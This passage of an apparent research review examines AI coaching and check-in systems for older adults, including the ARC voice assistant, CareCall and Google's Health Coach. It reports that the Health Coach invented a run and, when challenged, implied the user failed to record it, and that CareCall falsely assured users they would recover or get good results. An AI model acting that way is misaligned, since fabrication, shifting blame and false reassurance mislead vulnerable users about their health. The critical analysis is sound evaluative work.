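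She knew what she had done each day and didn't need a report about it, so she increasingly saw the summary as something for her son. A false nap was then no longer harmless, because it gave him a wrong picture of her life. But she wasn't sure he found the summaries useful, because he had never told her.

He was more relaxed. He took her message about the nap as a joke that included a correction, and he wanted more detail, especially about her heart rate. She worried that this would alarm him, but when he saw a low reading at 4 a.m., he sensibly concluded that she had been asleep.

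She removed only ten sentences, on three days. One described a spike in her heart rate, and the researchers thought she removed it because she didn't want her son to worry. On a day when she was ill, she left in a description of her day as "restful" but sent him a message about her fever and cough. Being able to add a comment was more useful here than being able to delete, because no sensor had recorded how miserable she felt.

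Before the summaries began, she was happy to share everything in them but liked having the option to hold something back. Her reservations about the heart-rate details emerged only when real summaries started going to her son. The two older adults in the earlier interviews had no objections to sharing, and one called herself "an open book". Opinions about sample summaries may therefore underestimate how much control people will want.

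Her control was also weaker than it sounds, because the system sent her son anything she didn't delete within an hour. Mother and son had both agreed to this, but her email notifications sometimes went to the spam folder, so a summary could reach her son without her having seen it. Someone with memory problems might not recognise a false nap, let alone delete it in time. Her son realised that he couldn't tell whether she had removed anything, though he said he would be fine with it if she had.

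### From family reports to coaching messages

These summaries told a family about a woman's day and did not ask her to change anything, so the study can't show whether a false statement makes someone less likely to follow advice. She logged in on 95.6% of the days with a summary and her son on 90%, but that doesn't show that a coaching service with similar errors would keep its users. Both received payment and talked regularly to the researchers, and the son said he checked partly to give them useful feedback. The woman's annoyance grew as she came to see her son as the reader, so the same mistake in a private message might only make her laugh.

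The same kind of error can arise in a health coach, because its prompt also mixes what a person usually does with what she did today. Google's Health Coach, a paid chatbot that comments on data from fitness trackers, has made similar mistakes. According to 9to5Google's *Fitbit Air is a near-perfect fitness tracker*, it invented a six-mile run and based the reviewer's daily advice on it. Android Authority's *Google's AI-powered Health Coach is doing exactly what you feared it would* (2026) reports that when he challenged the chatbot, it admitted inventing the run but also suggested that he had failed to record it. One user in TechRadar's *‘Nonstop lies from the AI’* took the tracker off for a couple of hours, and the app recorded the gap as sleep.

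The coach can also invent a routine. In *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love*, Bhatia (2026) describes once asking it whether he could take two supplements together before bed. Almost every evening afterwards, it asked whether he was keeping to that routine, and he found no way to see or correct what it had stored. Google released an update in October that addressed the coach's memory, but *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike* (Stinson, 2026) reports that some users were still unhappy at the end of November. These are individual complaints from users whose ages are mostly unknown, so they don't show how often the errors happen or how older people respond.

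Such errors can do more harm in coaching because the advice may depend on them. If an AI coach treats Ruth, the invented 74-year-old with the bad knee, as having gardened for an hour, it may tell her to rest on a day when she has hardly moved. It may also suggest that she garden for more than an hour, when pain made her stop after ten minutes.

Labelling statements by the data that supports them would help here too, but the wording has to suit the reader. A coach can state what the tracker measured, such as 2,900 steps. It can mention a routine as a condition, so the message is still true if the person skips it: "If you're having tea at ten, you could stand up from your chair a few times first."

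The rule for missing evidence transfers least well to messages for Ruth herself. "No sign of her usual gardening" might be useful to a daughter, but "We saw no sign of your usual gardening" could make Ruth feel watched, as a similar message did in the Swedish workshops. She already knows whether she gardened, so if the advice depends on it, the coach should ask her. Otherwise, it can leave the garden out.

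## A voice assistant for healthy habits tried by 80 older adults

*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ARC, a voice assistant built at Cornell Tech in New York, used what it knew about each person. Eighty people aged 65 to 80 talked to it over three days. ARC's replies suited the topic of each conversation, but they were barely closer to the person's own profile than to someone else's. In sessions about exercise, ARC also left out nearly half of the evidence-based steps it was supposed to deliver. Participants still tended to feel that it had tailored the conversations to them.

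The team did not measure participants' health or whether they became more active. They eventually want to offer ARC to people with mild cognitive impairment, but tried it on older adults in general to find faults before involving more vulnerable people. The results therefore don't show how well someone with memory problems would cope with it.

### Six conversations in three days

Participants began with a questionnaire about their mood, memory, illnesses, sleep, social life and activity. They estimated their daily steps because nobody wore a tracker for the study. GPT-4o turned the answers into a baseline profile with mental, cognitive, physical and social parts, which was included in ARC's prompts. GPT-4o also summarised each conversation, and parts of the summary were included in the prompts for later conversations. For example, what someone reported about their mood on the first day could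 inform the exercise session on the second.

People spoke to ARC through a tablet. ARC ran on a December 2024 version of GPT-4o that takes in and produces speech. It waited for three seconds of silence before replying, to allow for slower speakers. Newer models might follow the programme better.

Participants had two sessions a day. On the first day, ARC asked about mood and then about memory and thinking, with instructions not to give advice. The second day covered physical wellness (activity, sleep and stress) and memory strategies, such as forming a mental picture to remember a shopping list. On the third day, participants talked about their social lives and then their past.

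Each session had a protocol that set its goal, required steps, limits and ending, but the model generated the wording. The physical session combined motivational interviewing with behavioural activation, a method that helps people plan activities they find rewarding. ARC was supposed to ask about current habits and reasons for change, then help the person settle on a small, realistic plan. Each kind of session happened only once, so ARC never had to ask anyone whether they had carried out the plan.

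ARC also had two layers of safety rules. Microsoft's content filter screened for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The prompt added rules such as declining to diagnose, not endorsing false health claims, and directing anyone who mentioned suicide to a crisis line. Most of these rules deal with risky things a user might say, so they would probably do little to stop ARC from telling the invented Ruth that a daily walk will cure her knee. The team did not formally test how well the rules worked.

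Viranda and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, the paid research site the Michigan team also used. Of the 98 people who enrolled, 80 completed all three days. Their average age was 70.5, 88.8% had used ChatGPT before, and all but four had some education beyond high school. Most reported little trouble with memory or thinking.

Participants completed 473 of 480 possible sessions. These contained 9,183 turns, where a turn is one contribution by either speaker. The average session lasted six minutes and had 19 turns. Participants received up to $20 for taking part, so these figures don't show how much people would use ARC without pay.

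### Ruth's profile or a stranger's?

Suppose ARC is talking to Ruth about exercise. It could ask "What kind of movement do you enjoy?", which is relevant to the topic but would suit anyone. Or it could ask "Would gardening from a stool be easier on your knee?", which uses her profile. Viranda and colleagues wanted to distinguish these two kinds of reply across hundreds of transcripts.

They compared ARC's words in each session with three sets of texts: the person's own profile for that topic, with the summary of a related check-in where there was one; the same person's profiles for the other three topics; and other participants' profiles for the same topic. If ARC had used Ruth's details in an exercise session, its replies should be closer to her exercise profile than to her neighbour's.

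To measure closeness, software turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity then measures how nearly two lists, A and B, point in the same direction:

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The top half multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. The bottom half multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) explains that the result can in theory range from −1 to 1, but for texts it usually falls between 0 and 1, with higher values for closer meanings.

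The team scored every reply and averaged the scores within each session. The table gives the effect size as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The last column converts d into the chance that a randomly chosen score for a person's own profile on the topic would be higher than a randomly chosen comparison score, assuming that both follow bell curves of equal width.

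| ARC's replies compared with | Average similarity | Effect size (d) of the gap | Chance that own profile scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own profile, same topic | 0.297 | – | – |
| Own profiles, three other topics | 0.172 | 1.81 | 90% |
| Own profile, closest other topic | 0.232 | 0.88 | 73% |
| Other people's profiles, same topic | 0.290 | 0.08 | 52% |

The close match between ARC's replies and the session topic is weak evidence of personalisation. The protocol required ARC to discuss exercise in the exercise session, so its replies would have resembled an exercise profile even if it had used no information about the person.

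Comparing the person's own profile with other people's is a better test, and the person's own profile scored only 0.007 higher. That difference is tiny, though 473 sessions are enough to rule out chance. It was largest when people talked about their past (d = 0.20), which makes sense because that conversation depends most on one person's life. The difference was also reliable in the memory check-in and the physical session, but not in the other three.

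The average may hide some good personal remarks. A typical session had about ten replies from ARC. If one was 0.07 closer to the person's own profile and the other nine were no closer, the average gap would be 0.007. The profiles also came from the same questionnaire, so many probably resembled each other, which could make the gap smaller. On the other hand, if Ruth mentioned her knee and ARC repeated it, the score for her own profile would rise even if ARC had never used the profile.

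Cosine similarity is also a poor test of whether a personal remark is true. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a sentence stating that funding may be available with a near-copy stating that it "may very well" be available. Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of the sentences raised it to 0.98. A reply that praises Ruth for gardening and one that sympathises because she can't garden might therefore score about the same against her profile. A system could also score highly for personalisation while inventing activities similar to her real ones.

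*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) warns more generally that cosine similarity can produce arbitrary results with some learned embeddings. This is less of a concern here because the ARC team used an embedding model trained to compare sentences with it.

### Why it still felt personal

After each day, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well ARC had tailored the conversation to them. The average ratings were 3.97 for health, 3.91 for abilities and 3.79 for preferences.

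These ratings are compatible with the small gap in the transcripts. A person who describes a bad night's sleep and hears a sensible question about it will probably feel that the conversation is about her, whether or not ARC has used her profile. Many remarks that suit one healthy 70-year-old also suit most others. The participants had no generic version of ARC to compare it with, and they had just filled in a long questionnaire about their health, which may have led them to expect tailoring.

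The rating for health was highest, at 4.17, on the first day, when ARC did little except ask about symptoms. This suggests that relevant questions are enough to make a conversation feel personal. If so, a developer could get much of the benefit without having the model make claims about the person.

Adding more personal detail may make replies worse. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study not specific to older adults, compared replies that used stored memories of the user with replies that did not. Users preferred the replies with memories in 43.3% of comparisons when the prompt called for cautious personalisation, but in only 34.6% when it called for as much personalisation as possible. With the second prompt, they preferred the replies without memories in 49.3% of comparisons.

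Viranda and colleagues also point out that the right amount of personalisation depends on the task. A conversation about someone's past requires details from their life, but a memory technique works in much the same way for everyone.

### The steps that went missing

Fidelity is how closely a system follows the steps of a health programme as designed. The ARC team measured it mainly by structure coverage and evidence-based coverage. Structure coverage is the share of a session's required parts that took place. Evidence-based coverage is the share of required steps from established methods, such as motivational interviewing, that ARC delivered. The team also counted drift, meaning replies that departed from the protocol.

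Three researchers coded 60 sessions by hand to develop the coding rules, and GPT-5.4-mini then applied them to the rest. The analysis covers 449 sessions. The coverage figures in the table are statistical estimates, and the drift figures are simple shares of ARC's replies.

| Session | Structure coverage | Evidence-based coverage | Replies that drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health check-in | 94.3% | 90.9% | 7.9% |
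| Memory and thinking check-in | 94.8% | 92.2% | 11.5% |
| Memory and thinking skills | 68.1% | 80.4% | 11.4% |
| Physical wellness | 69.5% | 54.1% | 24.4% |
| Social wellness | 72.6% | 59.0% | 5.2% |
| Exploring your past | 89.0% | 85.5% | 2.0% |

ARC was good at asking about symptoms and listening to memories, but much worse at the two sessions meant to end with a plan to do something differently. Viranda and colleagues write that a conversation can flow well even when it lacks steps such as drawing out a person's motivation, making an action plan or practising a strategy.

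Ruth probably wouldn't notice such a gap. She could have a pleasant talk about walking and gardening and never learn that she was supposed to leave with a plan. The ratings support this worry. Participants rated ARC most useful on the second day, at an average of 3.93 out of 5, although that day's two sessions had the lowest structure coverage.

Missing steps would also make a later trial hard to interpret. If people who used ARC didn't become more active, it would be unclear whether the method didn't work or ARC hadn't delivered it. Viranda and colleagues suggest tracking which steps are complete and which remain, as well as listing them in the prompt. Even if ARC completed every step, that would not show that the coaching was good, because the team recorded only whether a step took place, not how well ARC carried it out.

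Across all sessions, 455 of ARC's 4,338 replies (10.5%) drifted. The physical sessions drifted most and got worse as they went on, from 3% of replies in the first tenth of the conversation to 38% between 60% and 70% of the way through. In most of these cases, ARC overstepped the limits set for it. In the check-ins, where ARC was supposed to ask questions without offering advice, it more often did something the protocol ruled out for that kind of session.

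The team grouped consecutive drifting replies into 214 episodes. Only nine contained a wrongly grounded reply, the category closest to an assumed activity or feeling, and four of those came from conversations about the past.

That low count may be an underestimate. Viranda and colleagues report giving GPT-5.4-mini the coding rules, the session protocol and some worked examples, but they don't mention giving it the participant's profile. Without the profile, the model could detect when ARC contradicted something the person had just said, but not when ARC misreported an answer from the questionnaire. Only the participants could have spotted an error in the profile itself, and the researchers did not ask them to look for any.

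The automated coding was also unreliable for drift in general. One researcher coded 12 new conversations without seeing the model's labels, and the first author settled the disagreements. Agreement with the model was 0.82 for structure and 0.74 for evidence-based coverage, where 1 is perfect, though the margins of error were wide with only 12 conversations. But the model flagged only 15 of the 30 replies that the humans considered drift. All 15 flags were correct, so if the model missed half of the drift across all the study's conversations, the true rate would be about 21%.

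In a comparison on 36 other conversations, by contrast, the model flagged slightly more drift than the human coder, and agreement was only 0.22. The 10.5% is therefore a rough figure that could be much too high or too low. The low coverage in the physical and social sessions is better supported.

The team found no significant link between how much ARC personalised its replies and how closely it followed its protocol. However, ARC personalised its replies so little that the study could hardly have revealed whether personalisation makes it depart from the protocol.

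### Comfortable with the machine, less so with the family

An assistant with a detailed profile of its user can also share that profile with others. Viranda and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how comfortable they would be with ARC using seven kinds of data to personalise its support, or sharing the data with a clinician or a care partner, such as a relative or home aide.

| Kind of data | Used by ARC | Shared with clinicians | Shared with care partners |
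|---|---|---|---|
| Age and other basic details | 5.84 | 5.76 | 6.06 |
| Data from a wearable device | 5.50 | 5.60 | 5.25 |
| AI-written summaries | 5.58 | 5.50 | 5.06 |
| Chat history | 5.59 | 5.34 | 4.79 |
| Voice recordings | 5.21 | 5.00 | 4.50 |
| Memories shared in conversation | 5.04 | 4.14 | 4.59 |
| Average of all seven kinds | 5.50 | 5.28 | 5.04 |

The averages are all on the comfortable side and differ little between recipients. The kind of data often mattered more than who received it. People were fairly comfortable with clinicians seeing their step counts and sleep, but they were least willing to let clinicians have the memories they shared in conversation, perhaps because a doctor has little use for such personal stories.

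These ratings don't show that older people trust machines more than their families. Participants were asked on different days, and in different scenarios, about ARC using their data and about sharing it with people. A relative who reads about a bad night can also worry, phone or interfere, whereas ARC can only bring it up in conversation. No data actually went to a doctor or relative, and willingness to share can change when it does. The woman in the home-sensor study was happy to share everything until real summaries started reaching her son.

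Participants were more comfortable with care partners reading an AI-written summary than the full chat. A summary reveals less, but it can contain errors that the chat doesn't. Viranda and colleagues recommend separate permissions, which people can change later, for each use of their data. Ruth could then let an assistant use her sleep data for its advice but keep that data out of anything it sends to her daughter.

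### Check-up calls with a memory in South Korea

Three days is too short a time to show how people feel when an assistant keeps bringing up what they once told it. CareCall, a Korean service, offers some earlier evidence. Since November 2021, it has phoned middle-aged and older people who live alone, and in its early years it called them once a week for two or three minutes. Public officials monitored the recordings and contacted anyone who seemed to be in trouble.

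At first, CareCall kept no information between calls. In September 2022, its developers added a memory for health, meals, sleep, pets and places visited. A language model summarises each call, and the software selects which stored facts to keep so that outdated ones don't build up. *Keep Me Updated! Memory Management in Long-term Conversations* (2022), which describes the technique, gives the example of a note that a person has no particular health issues. When the person later mentions back surgery, the new fact replaces that note.

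*Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure* (Jo, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) compared the version with memory, which made 576 calls to 66 people, with the version without it, which made 676 calls to 81 people. Per 100 calls, people gave details about a health problem 59 times with memory and 27 times without, and expressed appreciation 88 times with memory and 50 times without.

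Memory probably explains only part of these differences. The two groups lived in different districts and used CareCall at different times of the year. The researchers also removed 27 people from the memory group because CareCall never referred back to anything they had told it. Those people had probably told it less, so removing them would make the group look more talkative. The ages of the people in the call logs are unknown, but the nine users the team interviewed were 61 to 81.

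Several of the nine were moved that CareCall remembered them. An 81-year-old woman whom it had asked about her toothache found it "more caring than human beings". Others disliked being remembered. A 61-year-old man saw no point in hearing about his old complaints again, and a 65-year-old man avoided questions about his blood pressure medicine by saying he was all right.

CareCall's memory also gave it more opportunities to offer false comfort. It asked a woman about her back pain and whether she was still seeing the doctor. When she said yes, it told her she would "be feeling better in no time". She replied that she was 86 and too old to get better. Here a service in real use overstated a benefit while relying on correct facts about her. CareCall had stored the pain and the treatment but not that the pain was permanent, and it asked about her back again in later calls.

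She saw through the promise, but another woman may not have. She told CareCall that she was about to have a check-up for an irregular heartbeat, and it answered that the results would be fine. She thanked it, perhaps taking this as ordinary kindness, as most people would. A machine that phones thousands of people will sometimes say the same to someone whose results are bad. Her thanks would also count as a success in a rating of how appreciative people sound.

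Jo and colleagues suggest asking how a long-term condition affects someone's daily life and what helps, instead of asking each week whether it has improved. This approach would also suit questions about Ruth's knee.

### Robin in assisted living

A longer trial of a newer system has just begun in the United States. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Mathur and colleagues, forthcoming, 2027) describes Robin, a program for Amazon's Echo Dot speakers. Robin has the same name as the fictional assistant in the scenes about Arthur, but its users are real people who live independently in apartments within an assisted-living community.

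Robin has a profile of each person's hobbies and preferences, and the community's activity schedule. It starts a conversation twice a day, at times the person chooses, and can mention the weather, reminders or an event that afternoon. The schedule is useful for telling people what is on, but it doesn't show who went, as the mistaken report of a yoga class in the home-sensor study illustrates.

One participant, a former English teacher, discussed her book with Robin and compared Robin to "a student who used SparkNotes", study guides that summarise books for people who haven't read them. Robin had found the right subject for her but added little about it. This is one person's opinion from an early stage of the project, but ARC's scores show much the same weakness.

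The team is still working out how to judge whether Robin succeeds. In earlier research with simpler voice assistants, they counted interactions and treated more as better. But when they examined a system that reminded people with mild cognitive impairment to take their medicine, they found that about 38% of interactions came from misunderstandings, such as people repeating themselves or asking why they had received a reminder. A long conversation with ARC could likewise mean that someone was interested or that something had gone wrong.

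Counting works even less well when the assistant speaks first. If Robin announces a concert and nobody answers, the log looks the same whether the person heard all she needed or was out. Zubatiy and colleagues now talk to participants every week instead of waiting until the end, so they can also ask whether Robin has got anything wrong.

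## Personalised activity messages compared with generic ones

ARC's users felt it had tailored its conversations to them, but its replies fitted a stranger's profile almost as well. Studies of written activity messages also leave it unclear whether personalisation improves a message or only makes it seem better. Participants clearly preferred texts that responded to what they had just written. But giving the model a personality profile made no detectable difference to single messages, and none of the studies shows that better-liked texts led to more walking. Most participants were also well under 65.

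### Five ways to produce a daily message

Song and colleagues ran their 30-day study mainly with university students, whose average age was 21.7. Ninety-three people enrolled, and 54 completed at least one daily check-in. At each check-in, participants rated things like their mood and their confidence about exercising, and wrote a few lines about their day. Software then produced a message using one of five methods, picked at random. Participants rated the message from 1 to 5 for how appropriate, relatable or useful it was.

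The messages were of four types: statements about the benefits of exercise (gain-framed), statements about the harm of inactivity (loss-framed), requests to keep track of one's activity (self-monitoring) and comparisons with other people (social comparison).

Two of the methods chose the message type with a contextual bandit, an algorithm named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler with several machines has to try them all to learn which pays best, but loses money on the bad ones. Similarly, trying out message types means that some people get a poor message. Before each message, the algorithm draws one plausible rating for every type, based on the ratings so far, and picks the type with the highest draw. It usually picks a type with a good record, but it sometimes picks one with few ratings because the range of plausible ratings for that type is wide.

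| Method | What chose the type | Text | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random template | Chance | One fixed text per type | 2.62 |
| Bandit template | Bandit | One fixed text per type | 2.76 |
| Model | GPT-4 Turbo | Written from that day's answers | 3.79 |
| Model with history | GPT-4 Turbo | Written from that day's answers and earlier messages | 3.89 |
| Bandit and model | Bandit | Written from that day's answers | 3.79 |

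Across 941 ratings, participants scored the model's texts about one point higher than the templates, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The three methods that used the model did not differ significantly from one another, so the bandit did not detectably improve the ratings.

This is less surprising given how the bandit worked. The word "contextual" suggests that it matched the type of message to the person, but the published formula does not allow this:

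expected rating = effect of the person's state that day + effect of the message type

The first part is the same for all four types. If low confidence lowers every expected rating by half a point, the type with the highest expected rating doesn't change. The bandit could therefore learn which type the group liked best, but not that one person responds to encouragement and another to competition. Learning that would require a term combining the person's state with the message type. Song and colleagues included such terms when they analysed the ratings afterwards and found little sign that people's state changed which type they preferred, though 54 people is a small sample for detecting this.

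Gain-framed messages had the highest average rating (3.74), followed by self-monitoring (3.22), social comparison (3.13) and loss-framed messages (2.93). Part of this lead arose because model-written messages were popular and GPT-4 Turbo picked gain-framing 60% to 70% of the time when it chose the type, so gain-framed messages were more often model-written. Adjusting for the writing method and other factors reduced their lead over self-monitoring from 0.52 to 0.23 points.

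The preference for gain-framing is the result most likely to hold for people over 65. Liu and colleagues found it among people aged 60 to 86. *Reframing Communication about Fall Prevention Programs to Increase Older Adults’ Intentions* reports that older adults were more inclined to join an exercise programme after reading a positively worded flyer than after reading a standard one.

### Why the templates did so badly

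The templates were at a disadvantage because participants had just written about their day. Hofer and colleagues interviewed nine of the participants and found that they expected a reply to match the effort they had put in. One sometimes wrote a whole paragraph and got a request to record minutes walked. Another said, "I gave this whole message for like nothing." Someone who mentioned the death of a close relative got a generic reply and felt ignored.

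A fixed text would probably seem less rude to someone who had not just confided in the sender. The study therefore shows that asking people about their day and then ignoring the answer is a bad idea, but not that generic messages are bad in general.

The model's texts were also longer, which Song and colleagues acknowledge may have made them seem more personal. They were less repetitive too, because there were only four templates. Someone who took part on all 28 days would have received about 11 template messages, seeing each template nearly three times on average. The one-point gap combines the effects of acknowledgement, length and novelty. A fairer test would use templates of similar length, in several versions, with an opening line that acknowledges what the person wrote.

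After learning which method had produced each message, the interviewees ranked the bandit's templates slightly higher than before and the texts from the model without history lower. The templates still ranked well below the model's texts. One participant trusted "the learning system" more than "just normal AI", although the bandit had learned only which of four fixed texts to send.

High ratings are weak evidence of accuracy. One message the model wrote for a busy student overstated the benefit of a 20-minute walk with the phrase "can work wonders". The human-written templates had the same problem. The loss-framed one included a warning that skipping today's 30-minute walk increases the risk of long-term heart problems, as if a single walk had the effect of a lasting habit.

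The study also provides very little evidence about motivation. Only 28 people completed matching questionnaires before and after it. They reported less guilt about not exercising, but agreed more with the statement that exercise is a waste of time. Neither change was significant after correction for testing 24 statements. Everyone had received a mixture of the five methods, so no change could be attributed to a single method, and the second questionnaire fell during final exams. The messages were meant to raise daily steps, but the results include no step counts.

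### One good message or a good impression

A message might work because it suits the reader at that moment, or because many messages together convince her that the sender understands her. Some of the same researchers tried to separate these effects in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (Hofer, Haag and colleagues, 2026). They studied just-in-time messages, which are short prompts sent when data suggest that the person could act on them. The 90 participants were inactive adults aged 22 to 72, with an average age of 37.2, so very few can have been over 65.

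Each participant recalled five moments from the past week and described them in detail, including their mood, the weather and their plans for exercise. GPT-4o then decided whether a message would have been appropriate at that moment and, if so, wrote one. It did this with four strategies:

- a simple prompt;
- a prompt with three random examples of other people's feedback, and several attempts at reasoning that the software combined;
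- a prompt with the three examples most similar to the participant's situation;
- extra training on the feedback examples.

Each strategy had two versions, one that used the participant's scores on the Big Five personality traits, such as openness and agreeableness, and one that did not. An agreeable person might get a warmer text, and a conscientious person a more structured one. All eight versions used information about the participant's situation, so even the messages written without personality scores were tailored in the broad sense.

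Participants rated 2,345 messages, about 26 each. None of the four strategies was rated clearly higher than the others, including those that took more engineering. Basing messages on personality scores also made no detectable difference when the researchers compared messages rated by the same person. But people who happened to receive a larger share of personality-based messages tended to rate all their messages as more relevant, appropriate and professional.

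These two results are compatible, as an invented example with Ruth and her neighbour shows.

| | Personality-based messages | Other messages | Average rating of personality-based messages | Average rating of other messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 16 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Her neighbour | 15 | 11 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Neither woman prefers the personality-based messages, but the neighbour got more of them and rates all her messages higher than the other woman does. The personality-based messages may have given her a better impression of the sender, which improved her opinion of every message. Or she may just be a more generous judge.

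Hofer and colleagues favour the idea that a good impression builds as people read more personality-based messages, but warn that their study can't confirm it. There are good reasons to doubt it. The share of personality-based messages ranged only from 40% to 57%, or about 10 to 15 of the 26 messages. Across that range, most of the positive ratings rose by about 0.4 points on a 7-point scale. For exposure to explain this rise, about five extra messages in a single sitting would have to make the whole set seem better, even though none of them was noticeably better than the rest.

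A difference between the participants seems a more likely explanation. Each participant's share of personality-based messages depended on which versions of GPT-4o decided to send one, based on what the participant had told them. The researchers did not set the share. It was only weakly related to the traits and situations the team measured, but the effect was small enough that a slight unmeasured difference could have produced it.

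The results on negative feelings are even weaker. The statistical model linked a larger share of personality-based messages to less anger and sadness, but the raw averages sometimes showed the opposite. More than 70% of participants gave negative feelings the lowest possible rating regardless of which messages they read.

The study's evidence that personality scores don't improve single messages is therefore stronger than its evidence that they build a good impression. To test the second idea, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive many, few or no personality-based messages over several weeks. Until they do, a coach for older people has little reason to ask for a personality test, especially as the people who tried Choudhry's prototype disliked long forms.

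### What it means to prefer a text

The study with the most older participants is *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching* (Mantena, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), in which 320 of 632 participants (50.7%) were 60 or over. The researchers created MHC-Coach by giving the language model LLaMA 3-70B extra training on 3,268 motivational messages by 25 experts, including fitness coaches and health psychologists. The messages followed the Transtheoretical Model, a theory that divides people into five stages, from not considering a change to keeping up a new habit.

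Participants read pairs of texts, one from MHC-Coach and one from a human expert, and had to choose one. When the texts were written for their own stage, 68.0% preferred the one from MHC-Coach, compared with 85.4% when the texts were general.

Both texts in the pairs behind the 68% were written for the reader's stage. Both results therefore compare a model's writing with an expert's, and neither compares a tailored text with a generic one. MHC-Coach's lead may have been smaller on the stage-matched texts because the experts wrote better with a particular reader in mind. But the two comparisons used different texts, so the drop may have nothing to do with tailoring.

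Nor does 68% mean that people chose MHC-Coach's text 68% of the time. Mantena and colleagues counted someone as preferring MHC-Coach if they chose its text in most of the pairs, which means at least three out of five. Suppose that everyone had a 60% chance of choosing it in each pair. The share of people choosing it at least three times would be:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

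So a mild preference in each pair is enough to produce the headline figure. By the same reasoning, 85.4% would correspond to choosing MHC-Coach's text about 71% of the time.

The paper breaks down preferences by stage but not by age, though its totals give the minimum share of older participants who preferred MHC-Coach's texts. Only 92 participants preferred the experts' general texts. Even if all 92 were 60 or over, the other 228 of the 320 older participants (71%) preferred MHC-Coach's. For the stage-matched texts, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 37%, so most older participants may have preferred the experts' texts.

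The participants were not typical older people, however. Of the 62,616 heart-health app users who were emailed, about 1% were included in the analysis. Almost four-fifths of those included were men, and half were already in the final stage, keeping up regular exercise. Only 37 were in the first stage, and people in that stage are the hardest to motivate.

A forced choice between two texts shows which one people like better at that moment. It can't show that either is good, because "neither" was not an option, or that people would still like the preferred text after a month of similar ones. It is also a poor test of accuracy, since the team asked which text was more empathetic, realistic, actionable and encouraging. One of MHC-Coach's messages opens with "Ready to feel great?" and promises benefits for energy, mood and health from ten-minute daily walks. Its advice to put the walks in a calendar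 and start on Monday is usefully specific, but the promise may also have led some people to choose it.

Two behavioural scientists who did not know which texts came from the model also preferred MHC-Coach, rating the likely effectiveness of its texts at 4.4 out of 5, against 2.8 for the experts' texts. These ratings are also opinions about what would work. In *Bloom* (2025), people who used a language-model coach made more personalised exercise plans than a comparison group, but steps rose in both groups, with no clear advantage for the coach.

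*Design and Rationale of the My Heart Counts Cardiovascular Health Study*, by Schmiedmayer, Johnson and colleagues, describes a trial that has been recruiting since March 2026 and will measure step counts. It is designed to send each participant a week of stage-matched prompts written by a model and a week of generic reminders to reach 7,000 steps. If people walk more with the model's prompts, the reason could be that the prompts match their stage, or that they are better written or less monotonous. Adding a third week of varied, model-written prompts that ignore the person's stage would help to separate these explanations.

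### How repetition wears away credibility

Messages with personal details can still become monotonous. In *Fitting the Message to the Moment*, Rao, Taj and colleagues (2025) sent stress-management texts to eight university students for a week. Each day the software picked an event from the student's calendar, and GPT-4 adapted an expert-written exercise to that event.

Some students liked the consistent structure because it made the texts easy to follow. Others found the phrasing predictable, and one said this made it easy to "tune out". With one calendar event a day, the phrasing became predictable within about seven texts. Students also found the texts formal and impersonal, which made them seem machine-written. One said a message from a language model did not inspire the same confidence as one from a real person. The students already knew the system used AI, so the style can only have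 reminded them.

Personal details could also backfire. One student who was going to watch a show got an exercise for performers. Another had been looking forward to an event until a text asked whether she felt excited, anxious or both, and she began to wonder if she was anxious. A list of possible answers can suggest a feeling the person didn't have. An open question such as "How do you feel about it?" avoids this.

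These eight people used language models frequently, and their average age was 20.4. Older people who have seen less AI-written text may be slower to recognise its style, or may not mind it. The closest evidence from older people comes from the CareCall user, aged 61, who saw no point in hearing about his old complaints again.

People can tire of a repeated message without doubting it. For example, someone may ignore a daily reminder to take a tablet but still believe it. Repetition damages credibility when it shows that a message has nothing to do with what the reader did. Suppose Ruth spends an afternoon gardening and is pleased to read "Great effort yesterday!" the next day. If she gets the same message after a day in bed with a cold, she learns that the praise comes whatever she does, and that the earlier praise was meaningless too.

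Tying messages to data, as in Adeyemi's nine texts, prevents this mistake but can cause a subtler one. If Ruth usually walks about 2,900 steps, a text telling her that everyone has slower days wrongly implies that 2,900 is low for her. She might accept it once, but each repetition makes it clearer that the sender doesn't know her.

A language model can vary its wording, but it also tends to repeat certain phrases and structures. Of the 12 sample messages Song and colleagues published from their study, six contain "why not", five contain "keep up", and most begin with sympathy or praise before suggesting an activity. These messages may have gone to different participants, but someone reading such messages every day would probably notice the pattern. The version with history was instructed to avoid near-identical advice, but its ratings were not significantly higher. Across all five methods,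 ratings fell by about a quarter of a point over the four weeks, perhaps because the novelty wore off or because exams were approaching.

According to the review *Promoting Physical Activity Through Conversational Agents*, participants in many earlier exercise programs often reported that the programs lost their novelty, and engagement fell. But more variety doesn't necessarily make people more active. Another review, *Active Assistance Technology for Health-Related Behavior Change*, describes a study by Bickmore and colleagues in which a less repetitive program that told stories kept people engaged for longer but had a negative effect on their behaviour.

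Showing readers that their answers are used may add more credibility than new phrasing. In *Insights on Designing the MINT (Micro-Interventions for Navigating Tension) Chatbot System*, researchers describe using a stress-management chatbot themselves for four weeks. They rarely found fault with the exercises, but grew frustrated at recording their moods and thoughts with little sign that the chatbot used them. They wanted evidence that it did, such as a brief mention of an earlier conversation, more than they wanted extra empathy.

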